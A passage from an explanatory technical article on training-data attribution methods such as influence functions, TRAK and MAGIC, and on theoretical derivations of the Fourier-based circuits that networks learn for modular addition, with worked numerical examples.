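−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

and removing the example changes φ by roughly the opposite amount.

For instance, fitting one weight w to the values 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(w − y)² gives their mean, 3. Here H is 3 and the gradient for the value 6 is −3, so its influence on w is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 6 would lower w to 2, but w would actually fall to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The approximation improves with more data, and with a thousand values the predicted change is 99.9% of the true one.

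Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017, but two of the method's assumptions usually fail there. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, but engineers often stop earlier. It also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, and Kreer, Wu and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) that in deep networks it typically has none. For example, the loss is constant along the earlier curve of solutions with pq = 0.75, so the Hessian has no inverse there. The Hessian is also very large, with 10¹⁶ entries for a network with 100 million weights. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal, which acts like a spring pulling the weights towards their trained values, and then to approximate the matrix layer by layer. EK-FAC is a leading method of this kind.

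### Avoiding the Hessian

Researchers test an attribution method by retraining the network without each of many random subsets of the training data, then comparing the actual changes in its loss on one input with the changes the method predicted. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted changes, so 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and 0 means it does no better than chance.

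TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, again uses a kernel. It treats the trained network as linear in its weights, with the gradients at the end of training as fixed features. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK compresses it with a random projection that roughly preserves the dot products making up the kernel. It then averages over several trained networks.

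Kreer and colleagues replace the Hessian with the noisy sampling that singular learning theory uses. The Bayesian influence of example i on φ, a kind of susceptibility, is

−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

over samples near the trained weights. When the loss is an ordinary bowl, this agrees with the classical formula. With one weight and curvature H, the samples have variance 1/H, so two losses with slopes g and h have covariance gh/H, and the influence is −gh/H.

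In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network. On the largest Pythia models they tested, Kreer and colleagues found the Bayesian method about a hundred times faster, but retraining was too expensive to check whether its scores were right. The method can also trace influence between individual tokens, and in Pythia-2.8B it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". It did worse than EK-FAC in a retraining test on a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Ji and colleagues found that such a sampler moved far from the trained weights of Pythia-1B, which is another reason to distrust unchecked scores for large models.

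### Differentiating through the whole of training

The most accurate method avoids both the Hessian's inverse and the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the entire training run as one long function of the data weights βᵢ and calculate its derivative exactly. With plain gradient descent, each step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σᵢ βᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)

Let Δₜ be the gradient of the final φ with respect to the weights at step t. The calculation starts at the end of training and works backwards:

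Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ) Δₜ₊₁

influence of example i = −η Σₜ Δₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)

Here Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. The method multiplies by it but never has to invert it.

A model with one weight w, starting at 0, trains for two steps on one example with loss ½(w − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5. The weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Each step adds 0.25 to the example's influence on the final weight, for a total of 0.5. This is the exact rate of change at β = 1, because multiplying the example's loss by β gives a final weight of 1 − (1 − β/2)². The classical formula gives only 0.25 at w = 0.75, since it assumes that training has finished. Extrapolating from the exact rate to β = 0 predicts a final weight of 0.25 without the example, but with no data the weight would stay at 0. As with classical influence functions, the approximation works best when the removed examples are a small part of the data.

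The following scores come from retraining tests in which each network kept its seed.

| Network | Data removed | MAGIC's score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
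| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on simple stories | 1% | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on simple stories | 5% | 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |

Later figures in the table are from *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026). In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, earlier methods scored only about 0.25 on the ResNet and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

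TRAK supports Simon and colleagues' point that theory already helps here, because its kernel comes from work on infinitely wide networks. MAGIC does much better than TRAK using little more than the chain rule and a clever way of storing the training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) had already made it practical to compute derivatives through training for models with up to 2 billion weights.

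MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every output it explains, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the time TRAK and EK-FAC take hardly grows with the number of outputs, so they are faster for explaining thousands.

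Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by combining outputs. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can give the influences on any weighted sum of outputs. From a limited number of these sums, plus one forward pass for each, their methods estimate the influences on every output separately. With 100 backward passes for 500 outputs, their better method for predicting the effect of removing training examples scored 0.45 on the ResNet and 0.55 on the GPT-2-style model. These scores are far below MAGIC's but better than those of the alternatives using the same amount of computation.

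They also found that a method can be accurate in total but poor on most individual outputs. One of their two methods recovered the ResNet's whole table of influences with an error of only 16% but scored 0.34 in the retraining test. The other scored 0.45 despite an error of 78%. A few outputs with very large influences dominate the total. If one output's influences are ten times the size of another's, a method that recovers the first output's influences perfectly and misses the second's entirely has a total error of about 10% but is useless for the second output.

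### Is fine-tuning nearly linear?

Removing more data made MAGIC less accurate on the ResNet but not on the fine-tuned GPT-2-style model. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the effects of removing up to 5% of the fine-tuning data add up almost perfectly. This linearity in the data is different from linearity in the weights. The kernel formula assumes that a network is linear in its weights, yet the effects of removing A and B from the two-example data set didn't add up.

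In 2022, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word. Fine-tuning starts from features that already suit many tasks, so small changes to the weights may be enough.

In 2025, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland used a linear approximation of this kind to work out how learning one answer affects others. A small training step on question A changes the log-probabilities of the answers to question B by a product of three factors: the gap between the target answer to A and the model's current probabilities, the tangent kernel between the two questions, and a term that keeps the probabilities for B adding up to 1. If the kernel is large, an answer that becomes more likely for A also tends to become more likely for B. This may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers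 one question with facts it learned for another.

The approximation also explains a side effect of training a model to avoid an answer, which engineers often do when they tune models to human preferences. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and training pushes the least likely one down. The gradient raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer's score rises far more than the second's. After a step of size 1 on the scores, the probabilities are 95.9%, 3.8% and 0.3%. The second answer loses more than half its probability, even though training didn't target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why long preference training can make even the preferred answers less likely.

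The accuracy of a linear approximation depends on the learning rate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of what happens when a single example is left out of a single training step. Many attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent, so they derived one for AdamW, a variant of Adam that is standard for language models. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate they tried, the AdamW formula raised the rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate 12 times higher, it reached only 0.28. The error also grows with the number of remaining steps, because each step adds its own approximation error.

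### Long training runs

Language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, which is much longer than fine-tuning. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included single operations and problems that multiply first and then add. The test problems add first and then multiply, as in (45 + 7) × 3.

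The backward calculation failed for a model with 86 million weights. Its numbers grew by 0.4–0.5% at every step, and even the lower rate multiplies them by about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps. Common computer formats can't hold numbers above roughly 10³⁸, and almost 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the numbers during the calculation kept the scores finite, but the retraining test results were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which chance could easily explain.

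Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues restarted a model with 152 million weights from four saved states and attributed only the next 100 steps. The median score was at least 0.99 for three of the states and at least 0.86 for the fourth. A stretch of 400 steps in the smaller model scored −0.08, but that test also changed the batch size, so the length may not be the only cause of the low score. By late 2026, the best methods could very accurately trace the effects of fine-tuning or of a short stretch of pre-training, but not those of a whole pre-training run, even for models far smaller than commercial ones.

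MAGIC also requires the trained network to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard training procedures don't ensure this. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution often fixes the problem, but the method then can't trace the effects of data used in those steps.

### When retraining is itself random

Retraining on the same data with a new seed changes some outputs, so the effect of removing an example needs a more careful definition. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish the effect on one network from the average effect over seeds. For one network, they remove the randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, and change only how much each training example counts. A method that predicts this effect perfectly for every seed would also give the average effect, but knowing the average isn't enough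 to predict the effect for each seed.

Measuring the average effect of removing an example can take a very large number of training runs. Suppose the removal changes an output by 0.01 on average, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. Measuring the average change with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it. With the seed fixed, two runs are enough, but the result may hold only for that seed.

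Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text before and after changing the seed, batch size or optimiser, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was never above 0.09. Knowing which blocks helped in one run was therefore almost no use for predicting which would help in another. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and a method called TracIn also changed greatly when the training data came in a different order. In one comparison, an example had a large influence when it came early in training and a much smaller one when it came later.

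Kinds of data had more consistent effects than individual blocks, so for these models, attributing an ability to worked examples can hold up after retraining, while attributing it to one block of text usually doesn't. In the 152-million-weight model, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as normal among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and such patterns recurred when Lee and colleagues changed the seed. In a separate experiment with several passes through the data, a model trained without any of the worked examples solved none of the 200 test problems, while one trained without the same amount of random data solved 148. Part of this effect may come from the format, since the worked examples looked like the test problems.

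*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how removing a training example would change the whole distribution of outputs over random seeds, since an example can matter a great deal without changing the average. For instance, every network might output 0.5 when trained with the example, while half output 0 and half output 1 when trained without it. Removing the example then leaves the average unchanged but makes the output depend on the seed. The paper also shows that influence functions arise as a limit of differentiating through training, without the usual assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped. This helps explain why the classical formula can be informative for networks that violate the assumptions of its original derivation.

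## Deriving a network's mechanism from theory

Data attribution connects an output to training examples but doesn't show how the network computes that output. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the steps of the computation in the trained network. In principle, theory could derive those steps from the task and the rules of training. Nobody could fully check such a derivation for a large language model, because nobody has a complete account of what happens inside one. Modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock (with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2), is a better test because researchers have reverse-engineered small networks that perform it. Theorists have since tried to derive the same mechanism mathematically.

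### A circuit that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

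The finished network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the point on a circle at angle θa, where θ is k/113 of a full turn and the whole number k is called the frequency. The attention layer and the neurons then combine the points for a and b:

cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb)

sin(θ(a + b)) = sin(θa) cos(θb) + cos(θa) sin(θb)

The output layer uses these two values to compute a score of cos(θ(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

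With only one frequency, the correct answer would score barely higher than the closest wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The effect is easy to see on a clock with seven hours, which has only three different frequencies. If an answer is off by d, its total score is the sum of cos(2πkd/7) over the frequencies k in use.

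| Frequencies | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Lead over the best wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

For 5 + 4, the answer 2 therefore scores 3 with all three frequencies, and each of the other six answers scores −0.5.

Strong evidence indicates that the transformer works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part they discarded was mostly noise. The circuit uses ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

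They also tracked the circuit during training and found that it formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the test loss hardly changed. Test performance jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

### Writing the weights down

In the same month, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, published a formula for weights that solve the task. His network is simpler than a transformer. It has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input. On the numbers a and b, a neuron computes

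[cos(θa + α) + cos(θb + β)]²

and adds the result to the score of each answer c with weight cos(θc + α + β). The angles α and β differ between neurons. Multiplying everything out gives

½ cos(θ(a + b − c)) + other waves that depend on α and β.

The circuit needs only the first term, which is the same for every neuron with that frequency. If many neurons have random values of α and β, the other waves mostly cancel, and more completely as the network gets wider.

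With nine neurons, one for each combination of 0°, 120° and 240° for α and β, the cancellation is exact and only 4.5 cos(θ(a + b − c)) remains. A seven-hour clock has three frequencies, so it then needs 27 neurons. The right answer scores 13.5 and each wrong answer scores −2.25.

When Gromov trained such networks by gradient descent, their weights also became waves, and the angle in the output weights was close to α + β. The trained angles cancelled the unwanted waves better than random angles do. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar match for sums of four numbers.

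The formula extends to tasks such as a² + b², because the network can add a² and b² instead of a and b. But Gromov's networks also learned multiplication, for which he had no formula. They failed on a³ + ab² + b even when trained on more than 90% of the data, and he had no way to predict which tasks a network would learn.

A formula for weights that work also doesn't explain why training produces them. Other weights give the right answer to every sum without this wave structure, so a derivation has to show why training doesn't produce those instead.

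### Why waves beat other solutions

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) rule out the alternatives by comparing networks' margins. A network's margin is the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong answer, measured on the training example where that gap is smallest. Scaling up the weights widens every gap, so the comparison must be between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that if training penalises large weights very slightly, the network with the lowest cross-entropy loss has the largest possible margin for the total size of its weights.

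To find that network, Morwani and colleagues split each neuron's weights into waves. A neuron has three lists of weights, one for each input number and one for the answers. Its average contribution to the lead is proportional to

Σ (strength in the first list) × (strength in the second) × (strength in the third)

where the sum runs over frequencies and the waves' angles are assumed to line up. The penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose a neuron divides its squared strength equally between two frequencies. Each of the three strengths falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls to 35% of its original value, and the two together reach only 71%. The best neurons therefore use a single frequency.

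The proof also gives the largest possible margin on a clock with p hours:

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

For p = 7 this is about 0.0171. The 27-neuron network above reaches exactly this margin once its weights are scaled to the required size, so no other network with weights of that size can have a larger margin.

The theorem assumes that the number of hours, p, is an odd prime, that the training data contain every possible sum, and that the neurons square their inputs. It also requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons and an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. The theorem describes the best solution, not the path of gradient descent. In experiments on a clock with 71 hours, gradient descent approached the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, a typical neuron had only about 90%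 of its squared strength in one frequency.

Two observations fit the argument less well. The theorem requires the network to use every frequency, all 56 of them for 113 hours, but the transformer used five. Gromov's networks also learned waves when trained with squared error and no penalty on the weights, where the theorem doesn't apply. The largest margin may therefore explain why waves are a good solution but not why training finds them.

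### Predicting the order of learning

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) instead follow training from very small starting weights. At first the neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, so they hardly affect one another. Each one slowly turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error. Eventually one grows large, the loss drops suddenly, and the other neurons start turning towards the error that is left.

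For modular addition, each number a is encoded as a fixed list of p values shifted by a places. The Fourier transform of this list gives the strength of each frequency, and the theory predicts that the network learns the strongest frequency first. Earlier work showed that linear networks learn the strongest patterns first, and this prediction extends that result to a nonlinear task.

In one test on a clock with 20 hours, the list contained three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 neurons learned them in that order. According to the theory, learning the first removes 76% of the loss, the second 19% and the third 5%. The estimated wait before a wave appears is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a wave half as strong takes eight times as long if the neurons not yet in use are equally small.

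The calculation assumes squared error, neurons that square their inputs, tiny training steps and training on every sum. It also assumes that all the neurons for one frequency become active together. Kunin and colleagues proved that their two-step description converges to gradient descent, but their proof covers only a simple kind of linear network. For modular addition, they compared the description with simulations and found a close match.

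*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to longer sums and to operations whose order matters. For example, rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. The triangle's rotations and reflections form what mathematicians call a group. For a general group, irreducible representations take the place of waves. They are the smallest building blocks for writing the group's operations as matrices. For a clock, these are single numbers that correspond to the frequencies, but the triangle also needs 2 × 2 matrices.

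When the task is to combine k operations, the network next learns the representation with the largest value of

(strength)^(k + 1) / (C · n)^((k − 1)/2)

where n is the number of rows in the matrices, and C is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones. If all are real and equally strong, a representation by single numbers beats one by 2 × 2 matrices by a factor of 1.4 for k = 2 and about 23 for k = 10. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had suggested that networks learn smaller representations first, but experiments with two operations gave no clear answer. The formula explains why, and predicts a clearer order for longer sequences.

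The theory also predicts how wide the network must be. For a clock with p hours, where p is odd, a network with one hidden layer needs about (k + 1) · 2^(k − 1) · (p − 1)/2 neurons to learn sums of k numbers perfectly. On a seven-hour clock, the formula gives 18 neurons for two numbers and 16,896 for ten. The results of 2,205 training runs were consistent with this growth. Reverse engineering found the circuit first, but the theory has since made new predictions about when networks learn its parts and how wide the networks must be.

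These results have the same restrictions as the 2025 theory and also assume that newly active neurons stay with their representation. Training uses every possible input, which leaves no unseen sums, so the calculations can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network memorised first and generalised later.

### What the seed decides

Most experiments encode each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every frequency in such a list has the same strength, so for a clock with an odd number of hours, the formula predicts a tie. Nanda and colleagues' five training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, used different frequencies:

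| Run | Frequencies in use |
| --- | --- |
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The task is symmetric, so it doesn't favor any frequency over another. Multiplying every number on the clock by 2 turns a + b = c into 2a + 2b = 2c, which is equally true, but it changes the frequencies of the waves. When the number of hours is prime, such multiplications can turn any frequency into any other. If the starting weights are chosen at random, without favoring any number, every frequency has the same chance of appearing. Theory can give this chance before training, but only the actual starting weights and training examples determine which frequencies a network uses.

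Small initial differences can decide which frequency dominates a neuron. In a simplified version of Kunin and colleagues' equations, the strength s of a frequency within a neuron grows as ds/dt = s². If two frequencies start at 0.010 and 0.011, they reach 0.1 and 1.1 at time 90, so the second goes from 10% stronger to 11 times as strong. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also derives neurons with a single frequency and matching angles from the equations of training, but uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. It first restricts the starting weights, then extends the analysis to neurons that begin with several frequencies.

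All five networks learned to add, so the seed matters little for getting the right sum, but it matters more for studying the mechanism. Removing frequency 14 would damage the main network but not the one trained with seed 1. The networks' scores also differ, so the highest-scoring wrong answer can change with the seed.

### One algorithm or several?

Nanda and colleagues' circuit, later named the Clock, multiplies sines and cosines. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and co-workers described a different circuit, the Pizza, which adds the two points on the circle. The sum has length 2|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| and points halfway between the two angles, so the network can still compute a + b from its direction.

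Because of this difference, two networks with perfect accuracy can have their largest margins on different pairs of numbers. In an ideal Clock, the correct answer beats the others by the same margin for every pair. In a Pizza, a frequency contributes little when the points for the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, because their vector sum is then close to zero. With 113 numbers on the circle and a frequency of 1, the vector sum has length 2 when the two numbers are equal but only 0.03 for 0 and 56, so the network has to use other frequencies to identify the answer.

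*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts the dispute that followed. Changing the training settings produced different circuits. Plain networks with one hidden layer used every frequency, while transformers used far fewer. As its title indicates, the paper favours the view that a single abstract algorithm underlies these circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* had earlier attempted a unified account. As Morwani and colleagues describe it, the network represents a and b by matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

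Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a description should include. All these networks rely on waves, so they share a method at a coarse level. But the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms if the goal is to predict which sums are difficult for a network.

The proofs above cover only networks with one hidden layer and polynomial neurons, so they don't establish what mechanism transformers use. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that a full theoretical account of how transformers add remains difficult, and treats simple networks as a starting point. Kunin and colleagues cite studies that found similar waves in language models doing arithmetic, which is some evidence that the waves matter in larger models too.

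### From word counts to geometry

Text follows no exact rule like addition, but theory can still derive how some features of text are arranged. The simplest case is a word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used together have similar vectors. In 2025 Dhruva Karkada and co-workers solved the training dynamics of a class of word embeddings and studied how they learn to complete analogies. Kunin and colleagues count this as a case of a network learning in steps.

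The basic idea is to factorise a table of word statistics. Let M(i, j) measure how much more often than chance words i and j appear near each other, and let wᵢ be the vector for word i. Training tries to make

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ M(i, j)

for all pairs. With squared error and vectors of d numbers, the best solution uses the d strongest eigenvectors of M, as long as their eigenvalues are positive. If e is one of these eigenvectors and λ its eigenvalue, word i has the coordinate √λ · eᵢ along it. One can therefore calculate the arrangement of the words from counts alone, up to a rotation of the whole arrangement.

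Suppose the only words are the twelve months, and M is 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months and 0 for all other pairs, with December next to January. Because M depends only on how far apart two months are, its eigenvectors are waves, and a wave with k cycles per year has eigenvalue 1 + cos(30° · k). The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, k = 0, has the same value for every month. Next come the sine and cosine for k = 1, with eigenvalue 1.87, so three-dimensional vectors place the months evenly around a circle. Modular addition produces the same shape, but here the circle comes from the statistics of the text rather than from learning arithmetic.

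The same mathematics shows when analogies work. Suppose the row of M for "king" is the sum of a part for royalty and a part for being male, and the rows for "queen", "man" and "woman" divide in the same way. Then the difference between the rows for "king" and "man" equals the difference between the rows for "queen" and "woman". A word's vector is a linear function of its row, so the corresponding differences between vectors are also equal, and they give a direction that corresponds to royalty.

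Real word counts are less regular. For example, "May" is also a verb, and few concepts combine by simple addition. Simon and colleagues cite later work by Karkada and others (2026) on how correlations in data shape the geometry of features, and also as evidence that different models may develop similar features because their data have similar structure, which supports the case for a theory of data. But the arrangement of features is only part of a mechanism. A network could use the circle of months to work out that two months after November is January, but the word counts don't determine whether it contains a circuit that performs the rotation.

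### How well founded are interpretability's assumptions?

Simon and colleagues list four working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability: linear features, locality, sparsity and composition. They leave open how to define a feature and how to state these assumptions precisely. Without agreed definitions, nobody can prove or refute the assumptions in general, but the examples above show where some versions hold and others fail.

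Linear features can be derived for word embeddings, where concepts that contribute additively to the word counts correspond to directions. Modular addition is a counterexample to the stricter idea that each concept has its own direction. Its numbers correspond to points on a circle, with the largest next to zero, so they don't steadily increase along any direction. An interpretability method that looks for single directions would find a sine and a cosine and might treat them as unrelated features. A version of the linear-feature idea that allows planes as well as lines fits this case.

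Locality means that features and circuits belong to particular parts of the network. Morwani and colleagues derive it for modular addition, since each neuron in their best network has one frequency. It holds approximately in the transformer. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. But in a linear network, one can mix the hidden neurons in any reversible way and adjust the output weights to compensate, without changing the output. Kunin and colleagues therefore had to replace neurons with a different set of directions to apply their theory to linear networks. Even for modular addition, no neuron does the addition alone, because each produces unwanted waves that only other neurons can cancel.

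Sparsity, the idea that a feature matters for only a small share of inputs, has no general derivation, and the modular addition circuit is a clear counterexample to it. When the modulus p is odd, cos(2πkd/p) is never zero, so each frequency the circuit uses affects the score of every answer to every sum. The transformer is sparse only in that it uses few frequencies. Features of language may well be sparser, since most texts don't mention most topics. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether sparse features emerge because training minimises some form of complexity.

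Theory has at most partly derived composition, the building of complex computations from simpler parts. In Kunin and colleagues' theory, the groups of neurons for different frequencies learn independently, and the network adds up their results. This explains parts that work in parallel, but not parts that use one another's results. Marchetti and colleagues show that deeper networks could combine parts in the latter way. A recurrent network can reuse a circuit for adding two numbers at each step, so its width doesn't have to grow with the length of the sum. A network with several layers can add k numbers in about log₂ k layers by adding neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on.

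They built these solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them. In one experiment, trained recurrent networks learned one representation at a time, and the weights connecting successive steps mostly kept different representations separate, as in the hand-built solution. Marchetti and colleagues call this partial evidence and regard a theory of how deep and recurrent networks learn such solutions as a major open problem.
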